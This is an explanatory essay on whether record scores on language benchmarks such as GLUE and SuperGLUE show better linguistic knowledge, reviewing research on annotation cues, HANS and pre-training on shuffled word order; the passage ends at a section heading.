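# Does a Record Benchmark Score Show That a Language Model Knows Language Better?

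## What a record score is taken to show, and how it is produced

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from the words around them. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and rank them by score on public leaderboards. Since about 2018 nearly all the leading models have shared one design, the Transformer. It underlies BERT, the Google model at the centre of much language research around 2019, as well as the GPT series and almost every current chatbot. When a new Transformer sets a record on a test of language understanding, people often conclude that it has learned more about language than the models it beat. Written out, the inference runs like this:

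1. The new model scores higher than the old one.
2. So it does the task better.
3. So it uses more linguistic knowledge in doing the task.
4. So it has learned more about language.

Each of these steps can fail. The winning entry may be several models voting together or one lucky training run, so the higher score is weak evidence about any single model. The model may rely on a cue, a surface feature of the test items that lets it predict the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. It may do the task better because it knows more facts, or because its earlier training made further training easier. It may also rely more on grammar during the test than its predecessor did without having learned more grammar. A failed step leaves the conclusion unsupported but not necessarily false, so anyone who still believes it needs other evidence.

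The builders of the best-known tests encouraged the inference that a higher score shows better knowledge of language. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a benchmark meant to favour models that share "general linguistic knowledge" across tasks. Sam Bowman, a New York University linguist who helped create it, wanted measurable evidence of human-style reading comprehension, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019). The critique *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how the field then came to treat GLUE and its successor as general markers of progress.

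### How a model comes to answer a test item

A Transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how much every other token should count toward each token's new vector, and blends the vectors in those proportions. After enough layers, the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and about 340 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

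Pre-training sets those weights first, using a large body of ordinary text. BERT learned mainly by filling gaps. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15 percent of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. GPT models instead learn to predict the next word from only the words that came before, which Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes as the most common variant. In both cases, training reduces the loss, which for one guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The correct words come from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

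A base model fills gaps in text or continues it. Developers have used three methods to get it to answer test questions. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on labelled examples of one task, which produces a separate copy for each task. In post-training, they train it on a broad mixture of instructions, questions and preferred answers, which produces a general assistant. In prompting, the tester leaves the weights unchanged and writes the task into the input, with or without a few solved examples.

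In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In an example from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019), the premise is transcribed speech by somebody from Saint Louis who recalls the Cardinals as mostly a losing team. The hypothesis is "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." The correct label is contradiction.

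BERT receives the two sentences as a single sequence, with a special classification marker at the front and a separator between them. The marker has a vector like any other token, and by the last layer attention has blended information from both sentences into it. Call that final vector *c*. Fine-tuning adds one small table of new weights, with a row *w* for each of the three labels, and the model computes

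p(label) = exp(*w*<sub>label</sub> · *c*) / Σ exp(*w*<sub>j</sub> · *c*),

where the sum runs over all three labels. The new table holds 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 numbers, against some 340 million that come from pre-training. During fine-tuning the loss is −log p(correct label), and training adjusts the old weights along with the new ones. At test time the model outputs the label with the highest probability, and the item counts as right or wrong. T5, the model that Raffel and colleagues built, handles the same item as pure text: it receives a string that names the task and contains both sentences, and it has to generate the word "contradiction".

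This procedure does not require *c* to carry grammatical information. Fine-tuning keeps whatever lowers the loss on the training examples, which might be an analysis of who lost to whom or a rule of answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "always".

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the run of records

GLUE combined nine existing English datasets. In one, CoLA, the model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a film review is positive. Three concern similarity or paraphrase between two sentences. The remaining four are entailment tasks, including QNLI, where the model must tell whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WNLI, where it must work out what a pronoun refers to. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores.

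Because the overall score weights every task equally, one of WNLI's 146 test questions moves it as much as some 137 of MNLI's roughly 20,000. In September 2019, *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported a record score of 89.4, against 88.8 for the best earlier entry. Nearly half of that gain came from WNLI, where ALBERT answered four more pronoun questions correctly, for an accuracy of 91.8 percent against 89.0.

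To compare models with people, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. The resulting human score was 87.1, which they reasonably called a conservative estimate. BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points on one paraphrase task, but it had trained on 364,000 labelled question pairs, and Nangia and Bowman themselves had trouble writing instructions that matched the dataset's labels. BERT trailed people by 6.6 points overall, but by 10.2 on items where all five workers agreed.

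In the same paper, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT again with fewer labelled examples per task. It scored 80.5 with the full training sets, 75.8 with at most 5,000 examples, 70.7 with 1,000 and 68.5 with 500. Pre-training on books and Wikipedia was identical in all four cases, so the 12-point gap does not reflect any difference in what BERT had learned about English from those texts.

By early July 2019, within weeks of the human score's publication, a Transformer called XLNet had passed it with 88.4. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had already prepared a harder replacement, *SuperGLUE*. It has eight tasks, again weighted equally, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, choosing the likelier cause of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two snippets. The best BERT baseline scored 71.5, against a human estimate of 89.8. Models closed that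 gap in about twenty months. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported 89.9 for a single model, and a combination of models scored 90.3 on the leaderboard as of 6 January 2021.

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019) kept BERT's architecture and gap-filling objective, but dropped a secondary training task, used about ten times as much text and trained for longer. It concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Several celebrated improvements on BERT had therefore been gains over a model that its makers had stopped training too early.

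| Date | Model | GLUE | SuperGLUE | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | 69.0 | Gap-filling with context from both sides | Devlin and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Jul 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 | 84.6 | BERT's design, more text, longer training | Liu and colleagues; Raffel and colleagues |
| Sep 2019 | ALBERT | 89.4 | – | Layers share weights; extra sentence-order task | Lan and colleagues |
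| Oct 2019 | T5 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 11 billion weights, over a trillion tokens of training | Raffel and colleagues |
| Jan 2021 | DeBERTa | – | 90.3 | Separate vectors for a word's content and position | He and colleagues |
| | Human estimate | 87.1 | 89.8 | | Nangia and Bowman; Wang and colleagues |

Some of the score gap between BERT and its successors comes from a change in how models did one task, QNLI. BERT judged each pair of question and sentence separately. Later entries compared all the candidate sentences for a question and marked one as the answer, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge makes the task much simpler. RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the test set this way, but 94.7 when it judged pairs separately on the development set, a separate batch of items used for tuning. RoBERTa's closest rivals also used the simpler method, so it probably did not determine their ranking, but it does widen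 their lead over BERT.

The comparison with human scores is no more reliable. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, cautioned that a higher average did not mean machines had passed people on every SuperGLUE task. T5, for example, scored far above people on the two reading tasks but below their perfect scores on the cause-and-effect and pronoun tasks. Raffel and colleagues suspected that the metrics for the reading tasks favoured machine-made answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that people and systems had mostly not taken the same test. The human estimate for the yes-or-no questions, for example, rests on 100 items, about 3 percent of the test set. By then the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE's.

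### Ranking by prompting

Prompting, the practice that replaced fine-tuning, began to look workable in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. According to the survey *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 solved examples in the prompt and no change to its weights. That was slightly above the best fine-tuned BERT baseline.

In 2026 evaluators rank models almost entirely by prompting. They send every question in plain language to the same post-trained model and score its responses by matching them against an answer key, running the code they contain, or having a second model grade them. They don't fine-tune the model on the benchmark's own training set, and many benchmarks no longer have one. The model may write pages of reasoning before answering. The tests that attract the most attention cover programming, mathematics, science and long tasks with software tools,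 and none of them is designed to measure knowledge of a language.

A prompted model doesn't first train on thousands of labelled items written by the same people as the test, so its score can't rise that way. But the score still depends on more than knowledge of language, including how well the model follows instructions, how the prompt is worded and what post-training happened to cover. Results for ChatGPT that Declerck and colleagues collected in 2023 show why a higher score is weak evidence that a model knows language better. On yes-or-no questions ChatGPT scored 86.8, against 77.4 for fine-tuned BERT. On choosing between two causes it scored 58.0, against BERT's 70.6. The sensible reading is that BERT had trained for the second task and ChatGPT had not, rather than that ChatGPT knew more English than BERT in one task and less in the other.

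### Linguistic knowledge and other abilities

Linguistic knowledge is what a model has learned of the rules and regularities of a language, such as agreement, word order and the scope of negation. It lets a speaker reject "the keys is lost" without knowing whose keys they are. It is separate from knowledge of the world and from reasoning, the ability to combine known facts into new conclusions.

Benchmark items test knowledge of the world as well as knowledge of language. One SuperGLUE item states that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and asks for the cause: the sun was rising, or the grass was cut. Both options are good English, so choosing between them requires knowing how shadows work. A model could keep improving on this task by learning more physics. The diagnostic set that accompanies GLUE, by contrast, includes the pair "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I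 have never seen a hummingbird." The second sentence entails the first, but not vice versa. To see this, a reader has to work out what "never" and "not" apply to, and facts about birds don't help.

Wang and colleagues built this diagnostic set of 1,100 labelled examples to keep such things apart, and tagged each example under lexical meaning, sentence structure, logic, or common-sense and world knowledge. But its results do not count towards the leaderboard average. Of the nine tasks that do, only CoLA tests grammar on its own, and it makes up one ninth of a GLUE score.

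Having knowledge also differs from using it. A student who knows the subjunctive may pass a multiple-choice exam by eliminating implausible options, in which case the mark is not evidence of that knowledge. The gap between having knowledge and using it can be wider for a language model, because training rewards every route to the right answer equally. A model may therefore have the knowledge and still score low, or score high without using it.

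### The case for the inference

A serious argument that better scores reflect better knowledge of language starts from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although the nearest noun is singular. A model that cannot find the subject might give "is" and "are" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that can find it might give "are" a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01. Over billions of words, sensitivity to agreement lowers the loss, as does sensitivity to anything else in grammar that narrows down the next word. On this argument, a good enough predictor has to acquire grammar, and better scores would follow from better prediction. Millière reviews a growing body of evidence that language models do learn hierarchical sentence structure from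 text alone, even from roughly as much as a child might hear, though he regards the evidence as tentative.

Early studies of BERT supported the first half of this. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 of them. Researchers had used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a linguistic property from a model's internal vectors, to recover parts of speech, grammatical roles and much of the tree structure of sentences. In gap-filling tests, BERT respected subject-verb agreement even with distracting clauses between subject and verb, and even in meaningless sentences, where knowledge of the world couldn't help.

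Scores on CoLA, the one purely grammatical task, support the same conclusion because they rose with the overall records. They measure correlation with the correct labels, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. OpenAI's first GPT scored 45.4, BERT 60.5, RoBERTa 67.8 and T5 71.6, while a majority vote of linguistics PhD students had earlier reached 71.3 on a sample of the data. Fine-tuning accounts for part of the models' scores, since BERT fell to 37.2 when it was fine-tuned on only 500 labelled sentences. But 37.2 is still far above guessing, and 500 examples are hardly enough to teach English grammar from nothing.

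The second half of the argument, that better prediction leads to better scores, is weaker. Lan and colleagues trained a small ALBERT with and without an additional exercise, detecting whether two consecutive passages had been swapped. The model trained with the exercise filled gaps slightly less accurately, 54.0 percent against 54.9, yet its average over a set of language tasks was higher, 80.1 against 79.0. The order of passages is a linguistic matter too, but the gain came from that particular skill and not from a better grasp of the language in general. The higher-scoring model also did not always appear to represent grammar better internally. Rogers and colleagues cite a comparison in which RoBERTa did better than BERT under one method of extracting sentence trees and worse under another, although RoBERTa led by eight points on GLUE.

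In their survey, Rogers and colleagues also consider whether BERT uses its knowledge of grammar. In one gap-filling study, BERT's predictions stayed the same after the experimenter shuffled the words, cut sentences short, or removed subjects and objects. They reasoned that either BERT's knowledge of grammar was incomplete or BERT did not need it for its tasks. They thought the second more likely because another team had explicitly trained BERT in parsing before fine-tuning it, and its scores on later tasks had barely changed.

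## Answering correctly from cues in the test data

A model can answer test items correctly without using grammar if the items contain simpler cues to the answer. Many well-known test sets contain such cues to some degree because of how people wrote them. For MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 570,000 sentence pairs, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers wrote in predictable ways. They often made a contradiction by adding a negation, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became cues for that label. For a neutral hypothesis they added a purpose or a cause, as in "A woman is selling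 bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For an entailed one they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the premise.

The instructions may have encouraged this. SNLI's guidelines illustrated entailment with a premise about two dogs in a field and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the five words most indicative of entailment in the dataset. None of these items is wrong individually, but the wording of the hypothesis is a strong predictor of the label.

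A model learns these cues during fine-tuning because they lower the loss. Suppose 80 percent of the hypotheses containing "never" are contradictions and the other two labels share the rest equally. A model that gives each label a probability of one third has an average loss of ln 3, or 1.10, on those items. A model that has learned only these proportions has a loss of 0.64 without using the premise. The cue also works on the test set, because workers with the same habits wrote it.

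### Hiding the premise

Researchers usually check for such cues with a partial-input test. They train a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, and compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label. Without a premise the question has no proper answer, so any accuracy above that baseline comes from cues. Gururangan and colleagues used a very simple classifier, based only on which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur. It correctly labelled two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MNLI.

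They then divided each test set into items the classifier got right and items it got wrong, and tested three strong models from just before BERT on both parts. The best of them, DIIN, did much worse on the items the classifier got wrong.

| Test set | Commonest label | Hypothesis only | DIIN, all items | DIIN, items the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 72.7 |
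| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 77.0 | 64.1 |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 64.4 |

Gururangan and colleagues probably went too far in concluding that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. A model that only did what the classifier did would score zero on the items the classifier missed, but DIIN got 64 to 73 percent of them right, so it must often have used the premise. The test does show that the headline scores overstate how well these models compare two sentences.

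### HANS and word overlap

Some cues involve both sentences, so hiding the premise can't reveal them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis was made up of words from the premise. MNLI's training set contains 2,158 items where that rule gives the right answer and only 261 where it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could get them right by using the negation as a second cue and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

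Their test set, HANS, covers three versions of the rule, each narrower than the one before. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The rule works on half of the examples and fails on the rest, so guessing would score 50 percent. They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI, where it reached 84 percent, and then tested it on HANS without further training.

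| Heuristic: the premise entails... | Example where it fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

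When the hypothesis swapped subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators"), BERT got none right. People also find HANS hard, but crowdworkers made about as many errors when the hypothesis followed from the premise as when it didn't. They averaged 76 percent, while three linguists averaged 97 percent.

BERT may have been able to tell a subject from an object despite this failure. The same version of BERT had done well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require finding the subject. McCoy and colleagues thought brief fine-tuning was unlikely to have erased that ability. In their view, MNLI had not made clear how subjects and objects affect entailment. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT scored 100 percent in every category, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4 percent against 84.1).

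BERT might have memorised the templates, so the researchers also trained it with some sentence types left out. It carried over what it had learned about opening adverbs, correctly deciding in 84 percent of cases that a sentence like "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail "The artists saw the authors". But it scored zero on passives that did entail their hypothesis. The only passives left in the added examples were non-entailments, so BERT had apparently replaced one cue with another, learning that a passive premise signals non-entailment.

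It is also unclear how much of the HANS failure comes from word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared non-entailed items with high overlap from HANS and from MNLI itself. Models fine-tuned on MNLI got 56.2 percent of the HANS items right and 93.6 percent of the MNLI items. Part of the drop may come from constructions that are common in HANS but rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". That would still suggest a weakness in grammar, since passives are ordinary English.

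### Balancing out the word "not"

A third kind of experiment changes the test so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this with a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason, and two candidate warrants, which are assumptions that would link the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

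Niven and Kao fine-tuned the large BERT 20 times with different random seeds. The best run scored 77 percent, three points below the score of people without training in the task. The result was suspicious because the task seems to require facts about search engines and monopolies that the items don't supply. When they gave BERT only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, the best run still scored 71 percent.

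The strongest single cue was the word "not". It appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64 percent of items, and in 61 percent of those it was in the correct one. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing on the rest would therefore score about 57 percent (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). In the test set alone, choosing by this word was hardly better than guessing, so BERT must have combined it with other cues.

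Niven and Kao removed the cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other warrant becomes correct. The two items contain the same pair of warrants but have opposite answers, so any rule that uses only the warrants gets one of the two right. On this balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53 percent and its runs averaged 50 percent.

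Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." The evidence supports this conclusion for the models fine-tuned on this task. It is weaker for BERT before fine-tuning, because 1,210 training items full of easy cues are a poor way to teach a model to follow an argument.

### From the dataset to the model

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that success on a partial-input test "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use such cues. They took 600 items, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset, that a simple model had labelled correctly with the help of likely cues. They then rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, but left the sentence containing the cue unchanged. In one SNLI item,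 the context describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited context, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis follows.

A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong every time. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the original data with all its cues, got 75 to 90 percent right for seven of the eight kinds of change. It got only 42 percent right for the eighth, in which a neutral item became an entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and found that some fully trained models rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

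Even when a model given only part of the input does no better than chance, the dataset may still contain cues that reveal the answer. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an experiment in which one code word was added to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination identified the label. A classifier that saw one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could score perfectly without understanding either.

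When cues can answer most of a test, a model can score high on it without linguistic knowledge. If a fine-tuned model fails on items where the cue gives the wrong answer, it was not applying that knowledge to those items. Neither result shows that the pre-trained model lacked the knowledge. BERT, for example, succeeds at agreement but, once fine-tuned, fails at subject-object swaps. A new model's three extra points on MNLI could therefore come from better grammar or from better use of the crowd workers' writing habits, and the score would be the same in both cases.

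### Filtered tests, harder tests and larger models

One response is to remove test items that models can answer from such cues. *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of pronoun problems, did this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on 6,000 of its 53,000 items, discarding those, and using the model to turn the rest into vectors. Its algorithm, AFLite, then repeatedly discards items whose answers simple classifiers can predict from the vectors. According to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), the advantage is that AFLite can remove cues nobody has identified.

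But filtering can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues had pointed out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a cue for the other two labels. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a recent example. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage. A classifier trained on only the answer options, without the passages, scored 87 percent. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version, it scored 93 percent.

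Another response is to collect harder test items. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), or ANLI, had annotators write hypotheses intended to fool a strong model, over three rounds. RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 43.3 percent on the second round and 43.0 on the third, compared with 42.6 and 41.5 when the premise was hidden. The test was too hard for the models of 2019, but its hypotheses still contained enough cues for a model to score eight or nine points above chance without seeing the premise.

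The best argument for inferring knowledge from scores is that better models also do better on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on MNLI. Overall on HANS, the small BERT averaged 62.5 percent, the large BERT 71.4, the small RoBERTa 74.1 and the large RoBERTa 77.1. Their MNLI scores rose in the same order, from 84.5 to 89.1. A model with BERT's architecture but no pre-training scored 49.9 on HANS, about chance.

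Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a small number of training items. MNLI's 393,000 training examples include 727 non-entailments whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. When they removed the non-entailments with the most word overlap, most of the pre-trained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of items at random made no difference. So pre-training helped the models learn from rare exceptions, but they still needed some. The gain also did not extend to every test of this kind. On a set of question pairs with the same words in a different order, the large RoBERTa scored 39.5 percent and the network without pre-training scored 40.6 percent.

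Other evidence weakens the link between leaderboard rank and HANS accuracy. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Two models with equal MNLI scores can therefore differ considerably on HANS, as can two runs of the same model. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) confirmed that large versions of a model beat small ones, but it also found that the small RoBERTa beat the large BERT. The original failure is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), a newly fine-tuned BERT got 9.5, 1.4 and 5.3 percent right on the three groups of HANS items where the rules fail.

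### Cues in tests of current models

Prompted models don't train on a benchmark's own items, but the tests still contain the cues. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, which asks models to choose between a true answer and a popular falsehood. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only six surface features of each answer, including its length and its number of negations and hedges. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, against 50 for guessing. Most of that advantage came from negation, which is partly natural in a test about misconceptions, where the truth is often "no". In HaluEval QA, a test of spotting made-up answers, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, a difference the task doesn't justify. They found few such cues in ANLI, and discarding 314 of TruthfulQA's 790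 pairs brought accuracy from its cues close to chance level.

Models can also learn cues during post-training. The open model Tülu 3 tends to write "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part maths questions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this habit to a subset of the model's training data, and the habit disappeared when the researchers removed the phrase from the data.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a subtler cue, the link between the shape of a sentence and its subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, which are open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, on 21,606 factual prompts. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Prompts about countries, for example, followed the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." Then they tested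 the models on the same facts, using either the pattern that belonged to that type of fact or one that belonged to another. The largest model gave the right answer this often:

| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
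| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Prompts with antonyms did as well as prompts with synonyms when they followed the usual sentence pattern, so meaning hardly mattered as long as the pattern was familiar. Results for the smaller models were similar. The experiment's design favored this outcome because the wording was deliberately neutral. The sentence pattern was therefore often the best clue to which fact to give, and learning it helped a model answer correctly.

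Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, using prompts from a public instruction-training collection. On a sentiment task with synonyms swapped in, OLMo 2 scored 85 percent with familiar templates and 48 percent with others, GPT-4o scored 69 and 36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 with both. This evidence is weaker, partly because they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, which builds in some of the drop. They also tested no reasoning models, and they call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on the collection.

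Reasoning models make partial-input tests harder to interpret. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave these models only the answer options. Letting them reason first improved their accuracy about half the time, and their written reasoning included attempts to infer the missing question. Inferring a question from its possible answers takes knowledge, so a model that succeeds without the question isn't always relying on a shallow cue.

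In the most direct evidence on current models, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) prompted eight large language models with entailment items after deleting every noun, and calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. A model that fell from 90 percent to 62 on a three-way choice would keep about half. The seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36 to 70 percent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 on ANLI, which was designed to keep cues out. The eighth, the reasoning model Grok 4.7, kept about the same on both, 43 percent on MNLI and 38 on ANLI.

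The models might have remembered MNLI from their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. When they removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the items without those cues (37 to 57 percent). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more of their accuracy on the items without those cues.

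All eight models scored between 93 and 98 percent on the cue-free items with the words intact, compared with 98 to 100 percent on the MNLI-style items. The items were easy, and in most cases only one volunteer had checked the label. Still, these models can evidently draw the inference without a cue, though they use one when it is there.

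## Training on text with scrambled word order

English marks grammar largely through word order. "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" differ only in word order, but they mean different things. If a benchmark rewards knowledge of grammar, scrambling the words should greatly lower a model's score. Researchers have scrambled the words in test items, fine-tuning examples and entire pretraining corpora.

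Researchers scrambled test items before they scrambled training text. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI item in 100 random ways, never leaving a word in its original place. One hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". The premise was scrambled too, yet the large RoBERTa still gave the right label, entailment. The model correctly labelled at least one of the 100 scrambled versions for 98.7 percent of items, while its accuracy on intact items was 90.6 percent. These figures are not directly comparable, because a model that guessed among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

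*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a second paper led by Koustuv Sinha, reports average accuracy over the scrambled versions, which is a fairer measure. A smaller RoBERTa scored 86.1 on normal MNLI items and 68.1 on scrambled ones, where guessing would give 33, so it kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy. On CoLA, its correlation with the labels fell from 52.4 to 4.8, as it should, because scrambling makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical.

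This RoBERTa had been pre-trained on English text in normal word order, so it may have partly reconstructed the original sentences from the scrambled ones. The paper's main experiment removed that possibility by scrambling the pre-training text.

### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues trained the base size of RoBERTa, which has 12 layers and 125 million weights, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. Before training, they shuffled the words of every sentence so that no word kept its place. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025) later used the same program, which turned "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" into "can when cooked eat it's your you supper". In three milder versions, Sinha and colleagues kept runs of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled the runs. They then fine-tuned every model on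 labelled examples in normal word order from seven GLUE tasks and from PAWS. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and it includes pairs, made by swapping words, that share almost all their words but differ in meaning.

The experiment included several controls to measure what a model could score with even less information. The simplest was a network with random weights and no pre-training, which learned only from the labelled examples. Another model was trained on words drawn at random according to how often they occur, so its text had the vocabulary of English but no connection between one word and the next. A third was trained on normal text but without position vectors, which tell RoBERTa where each token stands, so it received each sentence as an unordered collection of tokens. In a further test, reported in an appendix, the researchers shuffled words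 across windows of up to 512 tokens, which mixed neighbouring sentences together.

| Pre-training text | MNLI | PAWS | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 52.5 ± 21 |
| Runs of four words shuffled | 83.8 | 94.3 | 35.3 ± 32 |
| Single words shuffled within each sentence | 82.6 | 89.7 | 31.1 ± 10 |
| Words shuffled across 512-token windows | 77.6 | 77.3 ± 13 | 12.5 ± 6 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 0.9 ± 2 |
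| Normal, but no position vectors | 63.4 | 57.2 | 2.4 ± 3 |
| None (random weights) | 65.7 | 56.6 | 8.1 ± 2 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across fine-tuning runs.

Normal pre-training raised the MNLI score by about 20 points over random weights, and pre-training on shuffled sentences raised it by 17. On PAWS, the gains were 38 and 33 points. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, the fully shuffled model scored 3.3 points lower than the normal one on average, and the model trained on shuffled runs of four words scored 1.3 points lower. On a set of paired questions from Quora, full shuffling lowered the score by 0.2 points. These losses are small compared with the total benefit of pre-training, but not compared with leaderboard gaps such as the 0.6 points by which ALBERT took the GLUE record.

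CoLA is the only purely grammatical task, but its scores are too noisy to use. The normal model's scores had a standard deviation of 21, as large as its lead over the shuffled model. The model trained on shuffled pairs of words scored 50.8, well above the one trained on shuffled runs of four words, and word order can't explain that difference.

The shuffling program had also used the same random seed for every sentence, so it might have reordered all sentences of a given length in the same way, which a model could learn to undo. Sinha and colleagues repeated the training with varied seeds. The MNLI score stayed at 82.9 and the PAWS score rose to 92.0, so the main result held, but the CoLA score rose from 31.1 to 50.1.

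### Co-occurrence and what fine-tuning adds

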